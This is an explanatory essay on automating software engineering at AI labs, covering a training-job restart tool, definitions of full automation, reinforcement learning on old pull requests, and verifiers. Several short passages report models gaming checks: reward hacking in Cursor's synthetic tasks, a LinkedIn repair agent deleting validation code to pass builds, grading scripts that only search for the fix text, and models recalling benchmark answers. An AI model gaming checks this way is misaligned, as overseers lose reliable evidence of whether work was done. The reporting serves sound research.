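# Automating software engineering at AI labs: which parts go first, and when the whole loop could follow

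## What is the software engineering loop at an AI lab, and what would count as automating all of it?

AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, employ engineers to write and maintain a lot of software, including programs that prepare training data, run training across thousands of processors, measure what a finished model can do, and serve it to customers. The engineers decide what to build, specify it, write it, test it, review it, deploy it, monitor it, and then decide what to build next. This cycle is the software engineering loop. A subtask is one separable piece of it, such as implementing a specified feature or finding the cause of a crash.

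Labs increasingly give these subtasks to AI models, often their own. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a growing part of the research pipeline at leading companies, and notes that some people take this as a sign that companies are heading towards AI research and development (R&D) that is fully automated. But forecasters mean quite different things by "fully automated", and the differences are hard to see without a concrete engineering example.

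### A tool that restarts failed training jobs

A training job is one run of the program that trains a model. A large one occupies thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, for weeks or months, and with that many machines, failures are frequent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had a hardware failure roughly every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs. The paper describes ByteRobust, the system that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built to detect failures and get jobs running again. Suppose another lab wants a simpler tool of the same kind.

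Before a team builds this tool, somebody has to notice that failures waste enough time to justify it. ByteDance ran 778,135 training jobs over three months. In that time, ByteRobust identified 38,236 explicit failures, which leave an error message or an exit code, and 5,948 implicit ones, in which a job hangs, slows down or goes numerically wrong with no clear signal of the cause. Engineers also stopped and restarted jobs on purpose 9,582 times, mostly to change the code. A team can use figures like these to see where its time goes, but it still has to judge whether to build the tool before the other things it could build.

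The next step is the specification, which states what the tool must do and involves many of the hard choices. One is how long a job may stay silent before the tool treats it as dead. A hung job can print nothing until a timeout 30 or 60 minutes later, so a long limit wastes GPUs, while a very short one will kill jobs that were merely slow. Another is whether the tool should find the exact machine at fault or remove the whole group of machines around it. Wan and colleagues chose to remove the group, because a precise search can leave a vast number of GPUs idle while it runs. A lab with few spare machines might reasonably choose the precise search instead.

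An engineer can then hand the specification to an agent, which is a language model that runs commands and edits files in steps until it judges the task done. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Here the agent would read the code that launches jobs, then add code that detects a dead process and reloads the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model). It would then run the result, read the error message and edit again.

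The agent or the engineer checks whether the new code works by running a test suite, a set of small programs that each run the code and compare the result with what should happen. One test might start a small job, kill a process and confirm that the job resumes from its last checkpoint. Another might confirm that a job which finished normally stays finished. A test suite is one kind of verifier, an automatic check on whether a piece of work succeeded. Labs also use verifiers to train the models, by reinforcing the attempts that score well.

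The finished change goes to colleagues as a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that somebody reviews before merging. A reviewer may object even though every test passes. For instance, they may point out that a naive tool would endlessly restart a job that crashes because of a bug in the researcher's own code. The symptom alone doesn't show whether the code is at fault. Among 62 illegal-memory-access crashes in ByteDance's larger jobs over one month, 41 came from users' code and 21 from the infrastructure. ByteRobust can therefore roll back to an earlier version of the code as well as replace machines. Some labs have partly automated review. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for defects before the merge, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

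After the merge, engineers deploy the tool to the live cluster and watch it. Some bugs appear only at this point, because a small test cannot reproduce conditions on ten thousand GPUs. If a job fails just after new code goes live, it is hard to tell whether the code or the hardware caused the failure. Wan and colleagues report that detecting an explicit failure takes about a minute and locating it takes another 2 to 15 minutes, but one hang took their engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose manually. Finding a GPU that silently miscalculated took over eight hours of stress testing.

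Agents can now do some of that diagnostic work. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tried one environment setting at a time, found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days Anthropic estimates such work normally takes.

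The loop then begins again with a decision about what to work on next. ByteRobust kept one three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing productive training for up to 97% of the elapsed time. On a cluster that size, the remaining 3% might well be worth another month of an engineer's attention, but a test suite can't settle that, because it depends on what else the team could do with the month.

A new, self-contained tool is also a fairly simple example. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, complains that popular accounts reduce software engineering to "the undergrad programming part", in which a programmer implements a small function from a specification. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), an article on a study he co-wrote, lists much of what that leaves out: making old code easier to follow, moving millions of lines from one programming language to another, documenting decisions from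 ten years ago, and hunting for bugs that appear only when two processes interfere with each other. The restart tool will need this kind of work for as long as anyone uses it.

### Engineering and research

Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. The restart tool is engineering, while choosing a new training method to try on the rescued GPUs is research.

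The line between research and engineering is less clear in practice. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI R&D into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They count writing and debugging code as part of designing experiments, and watching large training runs for signs of failure as part of running them. So a researcher with a new idea spends a good part of the week on engineering. The eight researchers interviewed in Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, described their work in much the same way. They said that hypotheses and plans were vital but took up relatively little of a project, whereas coding and debugging took a lot of time and stayed central even for senior researchers. All eight expected engineering tasks to drive any automation in the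 following five years, though they disagreed widely about the pace.

Tasks also differ in how much of the thinking somebody has already done, and this division matters more for what follows than the previous one. Anthropic illustrates it with how its staff gain responsibility. A junior employee is told that the export button isn't working and fixes it. With experience, they are given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and have to work out how to reach it. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Both engineering and research have tasks at all of these levels. Work at the top level requires what is usually called taste, meaning good judgement, where no check exists, about which problem to take, which design to choose or which result to trust.

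### Epoch AI's task list

A list of everything people do at a lab helps in following automation through it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made a first attempt at one in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). O*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its tasks are too broad to be useful here. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly anything. Epoch AI instead sorted over sixty tasks at frontier labs into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

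The restart tool involves work in every category. Noticing the idle GPUs and choosing to do something about them is deciding, and writing the specification is designing. Writing, testing and reviewing the code count as building. Deployment and monitoring fall under running, which Epoch AI divides further into monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the service to users reliable. Working out from the incident records whether the tool helped is analysis, and telling the rest of the lab about it is communication. Keeping clusters "quickly recoverable" is also on the list, under running, so the restart tool automates part of a listed task, using ordinary code that needs no AI once it is running. People at labs were automating their own work long before language models could help.

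Automation is also a matter of degree. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The right-hand column below shows what these levels mean for one subtask, writing the restart tool's code.

| Level | AI's part in the task | Writing the restart tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An engineer writes everything by hand |
| 1 | Marginal: the odd lookup, some brainstorming or polishing | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error code means |
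| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything | A model drafts single functions and the engineer checks each one |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a human makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes the failure detector, then the restart logic; the engineer decides how they fit together |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks for a tool that restarts dead jobs, corrects the agent's course once or twice and approves the result |
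| 5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent produces working code and no engineer steps in |

Different steps of the same feature can be at very different levels. Writing the code would be at about level 4, going by what Anthropic reported in mid-2026, because engineers there supplied the goal and no longer needed to supply the method. Deciding that the lab needs a restart tool would be much lower, because the company still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. Review is harder to place because a model read every change, yet human review had become a bottleneck.

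Epoch AI built the list to show this kind of unevenness. It split tasks whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times, and tried to go into more detail where taste was involved. It acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. An average across the sixty tasks also means little by itself, because nobody knows which tasks AI has to take over before progress speeds up sharply, and some tasks may disappear. For example, a lab run mostly by AI systems might not need a memo summarizing the key takeaways. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future AI systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss most of the work.

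### Rival meanings of "automated"

A task list still leaves open how much of it AI must do, and how well, before the word "automated" applies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in February 2026 that people kept confusing the possible answers. He had predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code, and listeners took him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* he set out the steps in between:

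1. AI writes 90% of the code.
2. AI writes 100% of the code.
3. AI does 90% of software engineering tasks end to end, including compiling, setting up clusters, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does 100% of the tasks that software engineers have today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei said Anthropic had already met the first criterion, which he called very weak. He expects the fifth to happen too, but said the fourth wouldn't be enough to cause it, because engineers who have handed over all of today's tasks can move up to managing the systems that do them.

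The first two steps are measured in lines of code. Patel objected that by this measure compilers automated coding long ago, and Amodei agreed. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor executes. The history of one early compiler, which IBM finished in 1957 for its FORTRAN language, provides numbers that illustrate Patel's objection.

Before FORTRAN, scientific programmers wrote code very close to the processor's own instructions. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) describe a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. He guessed that coding the program by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. They warn that a single case is seldom a good measure of a system,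 particularly when its makers pick the case. The compiler wrote all the instructions, so this program had already reached Amodei's second step by 1957. But the programmer still chose the procedure and expressed it in FORTRAN. He also saw that the first output was wrong and traced the error to a line he had written.

A year later, Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported cost figures from a contract programming firm that kept careful records. A debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much in a FORTRAN program as in a hand-coded one. Coding and debugging by hand had usually made up a share *p* of between half and three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. If everything else costs the same as before, the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/4 of the old one, which is 63% when *p* is a half and 44% when it is three quarters. So the total cost fell by roughly half, and Backus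 adds that the elapsed time for programming often fell tenfold. The compiler wrote 100% of the instructions, but nobody could have worked out these savings from that percentage alone.

Software engineering employment didn't fall in proportion to the share of code written by people, either. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) points out that compilers now generate nearly all machine code but haven't come close to eliminating software engineers. It adds that an endlessly scrolling web page required a lot of custom code in 2000 but only a few lines and somebody else's library in 2025, and the number of software engineers grew over those 25 years.

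The comparison with compilers is limited because a compiler needs a complete and exact statement of the procedure, and an agent doesn't. An agent asked for a tool that restarts dead jobs will decide how long a job must be silent before it counts as dead, whether or not anyone wanted it to. In doing so it writes part of the specification, which compilers never did. The FORTRAN figures are therefore a good reason to distrust lines of code as a measure, but they are a poor guide to how far agents will get.

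Amodei's third and fourth steps are measured in tasks, which is better, but this requires deciding which tasks belong to the job. He and Patel disagreed about that. Patel thought that long memos about the grand vision were part of being a software engineer, while Amodei considered them the company's job and design documents the engineer's. By Patel's definition, deciding that the lab needs a restart tool may well be an engineering task, so AI would have to master it before engineering counted as automated. By Amodei's, it could be someone else's job, in which case the milestone would come sooner.

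Forecasters have tried to avoid this problem by asking what a lab would lose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later update from the group applies the test to the leading AI company and refers more narrowly to AI for coding. The test doesn't require anyone to agree on a list of tasks, but it only compares two losses, and both can be enormous. A lab whose engineering output would drop by 80% without AI and by 70% without its engineers would pass, even though losing the engineers would cripple it.

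Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, defines three levels of automation in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Machines reach *adequacy* in a field when they can make any progress without humans, which farm machinery can't do today. They reach *parity* when losing the machines would slow the field more than losing the humans, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing. The Automated Coder is a parity milestone for engineering. Cotra's own definition of full automation of AI R&D is somewhat more demanding than parity and covers researchers as well as engineers. It requires that the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold arbitrary. She also warns that for anyone who expects these milestones within a few years, changing the definition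 can easily double or triple the expected wait.

The strictest test comes from Erdil and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI. They count software engineering as fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. Nobody at the lab would need to be able to read the restart tool's code, know what a checkpoint is, or judge whether the agent's account of last night's crash makes sense. They think this could come surprisingly late, after AI has taken over a large share of other office work. In their view, software engineering may be one of the first white-collar jobs to have some of its tasks automated and still be one of the last to be automated completely.

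The natural standard for automating the whole loop is near the strict end. AI would have to notice the idle GPUs, settle the specification, write, test, review and deploy the tool, watch it run and choose the next project, all without needing a human engineer. The claim at issue is that AI first takes over the subtasks that a verifier can score, because labs can train models on them directly, and that specification, review, judgement and direction follow later. If so, the order in which subtasks are automated should help us estimate when the whole loop could run without human engineers.

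## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to implement a feature?

A language model first learns to program during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including a good deal of code written by people. This makes it good at producing code that resembles what a programmer would write, but nothing in pretraining checks whether the code runs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a verifier checks and scores the result, and the training program adjusts the model to make it more likely to do whatever scored well. When the score comes from an automatic check rather than from people's opinions, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

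To train this way, a lab needs many RL environments. Each one combines a task, the computer setting in which the model attempts it, and the grader that scores the attempt. Engineers could write these environments by hand, but public software projects already contain millions of pieces of finished work in old pull requests, many with tests attached.

### From an old pull request to a training task

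Suppose the lab's restart tool had a bug, and it restarted jobs that had finished normally. One engineer reported this in an issue, a short written description of a problem. Another fixed it in a pull request that changed a few dozen lines and added a test. The lab could later turn this episode into a training task:

1. A script restores the code to its state just before the fix.
2. The script separates the fix from the new test and keeps both out of the model's sight.
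3. The model receives the text of the issue as its instruction, along with the old code and tools for running commands and editing files. It works inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment that holds everything the project needs to run.
4. The model works as an agent until it submits an answer or runs out of time.
5. The grader adds the hidden test and runs the test suite on the model's version of the code.
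6. After several attempts from the same starting point, the training program updates the model to make the better attempts more likely.

The hidden test must fail on the old code and pass on the human fix, so engineers call it a fail-to-pass test. The grader also runs pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and should still pass after it. These catch fixes that break other behavior. For example, a model could stop the tool from restarting finished jobs by stopping it from restarting any jobs, which would pass the new test but fail an old one.

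The answer can also leak through the history of changes that a repository normally keeps, where an agent might look up the fix. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes deleting this history before training. The original issue text is often vague or doesn't match what the developers finally merged, so the team replaces it with a description generated from the fix and its tests. The new description states the problem, the expected behaviour and the names that the solution must use. This makes the scoring fairer, but the model then practises on tasks where most of the specifying is already done.

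### One-shot problems and long tasks

Much of the early work on reinforcement learning for language models used problems that a model answers in one go, such as mathematics questions or programming-competition puzzles. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) treats these as a degenerate case, because the model makes one choice and gets one score, with no feedback from the environment before its final answer.

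An agent fixing the restart bug makes dozens of choices. It might search for the code that reads a job's exit status, open the wrong file, run a small job, misread the error and edit something irrelevant before it finds the cause. Each command can change the files, and each decision depends on the output of the previous command. The score arrives only at the end and doesn't show which commands helped. Attempts can also be very long. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a training report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes training that allows an agent up to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). However, the report also finds that one-shot training on software repairs makes a model better at repairing software as an agent, so some of the skill carries over.

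Long tasks are also harder on the infrastructure. A computer can grade a mathematics answer by comparing it with the right one, but to grade an agent it has to run a real project. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how the company and its collaborators trained an open coding agent of that name. Each update used 8 attempts at each of 64 tasks, which meant running 512 containers at once. This load, combined with parallel experiments, eventually crashed the program that managed the containers, so the team had to spread them over a cluster of machines.

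### How scores become an update

Many of these projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Say the model makes eight attempts at the restart bug, and two pass. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 for each passing attempt and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each failing attempt.

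The training program then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the two passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other six. It ignores text from the computer, such as error messages. It also limits how much each token's probability can contribute to a single update, so a few lucky attempts don't distort the model.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a passing attempt included a pointless search, the update reinforces the search as well. Over thousands of tasks this should matter less, because pointless searches will turn up in failing attempts too. The Kuaishou team still considered a uniform advantage too crude for long tasks and used an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate partway through an attempt how well it will turn out, so the training program can credit or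 penalise individual steps. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, this critic also receives the final test results during training, which the agent never does.

Others have changed the formula itself. The coding company Cursor dropped the division by the standard deviation when it trained its own model, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor's rewards include small adjustments for things like length. Suppose that all eight attempts fix the bug, but one loses 0.01 for being slightly too long. With the division, that attempt would get an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only one of the eight to fail. Together AI also dropped the division, because it distorts the relative weight of easy and hard tasks.

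### Keeping the tasks within reach

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). With 64 attempts per task, as NVIDIA used, the chance that every attempt fails drops to about 53%, but each task takes eight times as much compute.

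Training on human examples comes first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and a model with no experience of human code would almost never fix a real bug by chance. Cursor trained an existing open model on more code before starting reinforcement learning. In a smaller experiment, its researchers gave one model three different amounts of this extra training. The versions that predicted code better then earned more reward in the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

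Some models also need practice at acting as an agent. Golubev and colleagues, mostly at the cloud company Nebius, started with the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real, human-checked GitHub issues. Its main weakness was that it followed instructions poorly, so its commands were often badly formatted. The researchers had it attempt each training task ten times, then trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. This raised its score to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%.

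A stronger model may not need this step. Together AI started from Qwen3-32B, which already solved about 23% of the benchmark, and went straight to reinforcement learning. In a dissertation that covers the same project, *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, Jain (2026) reports that imitation didn't help here. The team first trained four versions of the model on recorded sessions from Anthropic's Claude models, and all four stopped improving after roughly 100 reinforcement learning updates.

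Labs also choose tasks to suit the model's current ability. Later in training, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that the model had never solved and those it solved about two thirds of the time. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, applies a similar filter and then replaces any group of attempts that all pass or all fail. Jain reports that when the DeepSWE team swapped in two other public collections of tasks, too many groups contained no success and the gains were limited.

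As models improve, their training problems can become too easy. While training Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026, Cursor found that the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. In one method, called feature deletion, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase that has many tests, and the model has to implement it again so that the tests pass. This method doesn't need an old pull request. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. However, The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) notes Cursor's warning that such tasks also led to more reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the check was meant to measure.

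A model can also learn from failed attempts. The Kuaishou team gives partial credit to an attempt that fails but finds the right files or passes some of the tests. For tasks the model never solves, the team adds hints about what to inspect, which raises the pass rate to roughly 20%. It then has the model write out a path to the same solution without the hints, and trains the model on that path.

### What different verifiers measure

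GRPO will work with almost any numerical reward, so what the model learns depends heavily on the verifier. The verifiers that use the least compute don't run the code. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, compared the text of the model's fix with that of the human one. The reward was a similarity score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the answer was in the wrong format. The model saw the relevant files and wrote its fix in one go. Because the team didn't have to run containers, it could do 1,600 updates with 512 attempts each, more than 800,000 in total.

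The resulting 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but this took 500 candidate fixes per issue and a ranking step that did run tests, so the score isn't comparable with one from single attempts. The model also improved at mathematics and general language understanding, which the reinforcement learning didn't cover. The obvious weakness of rewarding similarity to the human fix is that a correct fix can look nothing like it, and a near-copy with one wrong character may not run.

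Hidden tests measure behaviour instead. DeepSWE's grader gave a reward of 1 if every selected test passed within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Over 200 updates, or about 100,000 attempts, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. Training used 4,500 tasks and took six days on 64 GPUs. The agent sometimes fixed the bug early, then kept editing files at random until it ran out of time, with the fix still in place. Rewarding these attempts also reinforced the random editing, so Together AI excluded from training every attempt that hit a limit before the agent submitted its answer.

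These scores are useful as before-and-after comparisons, but they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that OpenAI has since stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce human fixes from memory.

A company's own codebase may not have a suitable hidden test for every problem, but it usually has a build, the automatic process that assembles the code into a working program. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,000 changes at LinkedIn whose builds had failed and rewarded Qwen3-32B for making the build succeed. Its success rate rose from 7% to 27% on the validation problems and from 17% to 24% on the final test set. Around 80% of the errors involved dependencies, the outside packages a project relies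 on, and the agent came to spend most of its actions upgrading packages and rebuilding. This routine is sensible for these problems but much narrower than debugging in general. With three times as much training, the success rate reached 65% because the agent had learned to delete validation code.

The LinkedIn researchers trained the agent in a simplified copy of their real repair system to save computing time. In the real system, the trained agent did only marginally better than the original model. To avoid this kind of mismatch, Cursor trains its models with the same tools and setup that its customers use. The Kuaishou team instead varies the tool names, formats and scaffolds during training so that the model can't depend on any one of them.

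In machine learning engineering, where the task is to build a model that predicts well, the verifier can be a score on held-out data, which the agent didn't have when it built the model. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, tried this on 12 competition tasks from the website Kaggle. They trained a very small model, with 3 billion parameters, on these tasks. On average, it did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which worked in a strong scaffold but had no further training. The researchers chose competitions in which the small model could already produce a valid entry. Because the small model had practised these tasks, the result doesn't show that it would do well in a competition that was new to it.

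The study also found that ordinary training favoured programs that finish quickly, because they produce more scores per hour. This bias is likely to matter at AI labs, where experiments can take days. On one task the agent settled on a simple method that ran in under a second, although slower ones did slightly better. Yang and colleagues corrected for the bias by weighting each attempt in proportion to its running time. They also gave a little credit for intermediate steps, such as loading the data or training a model, because otherwise a program that failed on its last line would score no better than one that failed on its first.

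### Building tasks by the hundred thousand

This training requires a large supply of tasks. Golubev and colleagues started with SWE-rebench, an automatically built collection of 21,336 tasks from Python projects, and kept 7,249 after removing those that were unclear, too complex or unreliable. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 20 programming languages and produced about 32,000 tasks from 29.5 million pull requests.

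| Requirement at each stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also links to a written issue | 805,598 |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| The project runs, and the fix turns at least one failing test into a passing one | 41,349 |
| Three AI judges all find the issue clear enough | 33,049 |
| Three repeat runs give the same results | 32,079 |

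About 71% of the pull requests drop out because they contain no tests, and about 91% of the remainder drop out because they don't link to a written issue. Many more are lost because old projects are hard to get running. An AI agent reads each repository, tries to install what it needs and corrects the installation script when something breaks. With one try per repository, it succeeds only about a fifth of the time. The AI model's work on 21,692 repositories cost only about $1,900, and checking the candidate tasks took 26,400 hours of computing.

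The surviving tasks are mostly small, with a median of 34 changed lines across three files, and some are still flawed. For example, a test may require a function name that isn't in the issue, so a correct solution fails. Badertdinov and colleagues label such cases automatically. In a sample of 60 tasks, one of Google's Gemini models solved 34% of the clean tasks within three tries and only 4% of the flawed ones. Every project must also fit in a single container, which excludes systems that need several services or machines. A real fix to the restart tool might well fall outside the collection, since some of the tool's bugs appear only on a large cluster.

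The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba built a much larger collection, turning 33.3 million pull requests into 807,693 environments (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Universe*). An AI agent builds each environment by installing the project and writing a grading script, which must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The agent can satisfy this rule with a script that only searches the files for the text of the fix, so a second AI model rejects any script that doesn't run the program. Alibaba used the collection to train Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of its flagship models.

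Running this kind of training is itself demanding software engineering, partly because even a good task gives the wrong score if its container malfunctions. During early training runs at Kuaishou, progress was slow and often collapsed. The team spent considerable effort adjusting the learning algorithm before an audit found that the container system had failed in about 16% of attempts. Some containers timed out because the disks were nearly full. In other cases, a wrong setting led the grader to mark correct work as failed or failed work as correct. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* says that repairs brought the error rate below 2% and made collapses about ten times rarer.

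### Results from coding companies in 2026

Newer reports describe the same method at a much larger scale. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that has about a trillion parameters. Cursor's container system can start more than 500 environments per second in each cluster. According to The Indian Express, a Cursor executive told users that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model went into the original Kimi model.

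Cursor tests its models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Some of this gain came from the extra training on code rather than from reinforcement learning.

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do on a lucky attempt. If so, the average score should rise while the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts stays about the same. Both measures rose in training at Cursor and at Nebius. Over the whole of Nebius's training, the success rate for single attempts went from 11% to 39%, and the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts went from 31% to 58%. So the training did more than make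 the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes solve. But ten attempts would usually miss an ability that shows up once in a hundred, so these figures can't rule out that the original model already had many such abilities.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model that has already had a lot of it. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that Cognition built on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. Cognition's additional training raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, its own coding benchmark, from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests command-line work, the score rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, still less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%.

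## Which subtasks are automated first, and what decides the order?

If the ordering claim is right, AI should learn to implement a specified feature before it can write a good specification, and to fix a reproducible crash before it can decide what the team should build next. But that order wouldn't show that ease of checking is the cause, because easily checked subtasks also tend to be short, well documented and safe to get wrong, and any of these could be the reason they go first.

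### Researchers' predictions in 2024

The eight researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 all expected AI to take over engineering work first. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, gives their reasons in more detail. He divides their work into eight activities and rates how easily AI could automate each one:

- Easier: writing prototype code, debugging, and monitoring training runs
- Unclear: planning experiments in detail, making code more efficient, and organising training across many machines
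- Harder: choosing research directions and analysing results

This is close to the order the claim predicts, but Owen's reasons are mostly different. He mentions ease of verification only for debugging. He rates prototype code as easier because coding assistants were likely to keep improving, and monitoring as easier because it is often repetitive. Choosing directions and analysing results are harder because they require deep reasoning about unfamiliar situations.

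The interviews do contain an argument that checkability matters apart from training. All four participants who brought up reliability said that somebody has to inspect an unreliable AI's work, and that slow inspection could cancel out the time saved. A quick automatic check does much of this inspection, so it makes an agent useful sooner even if the agent is no better at the task.

The researchers disagreed much more about pace than about order. Two predicted that within five years agents would implement code and experiments from plain descriptions. Another thought a 20–50% gain in productivity was an extremely optimistic upper bound. By mid-2026, engineers at Anthropic could give Claude a goal and let it choose the method, so the first two were, if anything, too cautious about engineering.

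### The claim as lab researchers state it

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025), Patel asked two Anthropic researchers why AI had improved so much more at software engineering than at everything else. Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning, said it was partly because software engineering is "very verifiable". His colleague Trenton Bricken pointed out that people can check whether code compiles, runs and passes the test. Essays have no comparable checks. Douglas thought AI was in some respects more likely to win a Nobel Prize than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more layers of checking. His rule of thumb was that models do well when people can give them a good feedback loop and struggle otherwise.

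Amodei made a similar distinction when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He was very confident about tasks whose results can be verified, but had a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Patel took this to mean that Amodei didn't expect the models to generalise. Amodei replied that Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation from verifiable to unverifiable tasks. If he is right, the hard-to-check subtasks may be automated soon after the others, and we can infer little from the order alone about how long the whole loop will take to automate.

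The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, states the claim in its most general form. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
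2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The score can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

A test suite for the restart tool would give objective results quickly and could check many versions of the code at once. If the tests are good, the results would also closely track the code's quality. The suite wouldn't show degrees of quality because it only passes or fails the code, although Wei notes that averaging over many problems produces a smoother score. The decision to build the tool has none of these properties. Engineers would disagree about it, the answer would take months to emerge, and the lab can't easily try both options and compare the results.

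Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Reading code for correctness is tedious, but with good test cases anyone can check it quickly. So the order of automation depends partly on where engineers have already built checks, and a lab can change that order by building more.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. This is fairly weak support, because researchers choose benchmark tasks that they can score. He himself says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If AI had made equally good progress on tasks that are hard to score, benchmarks would hardly show it.

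### Why labs started with code

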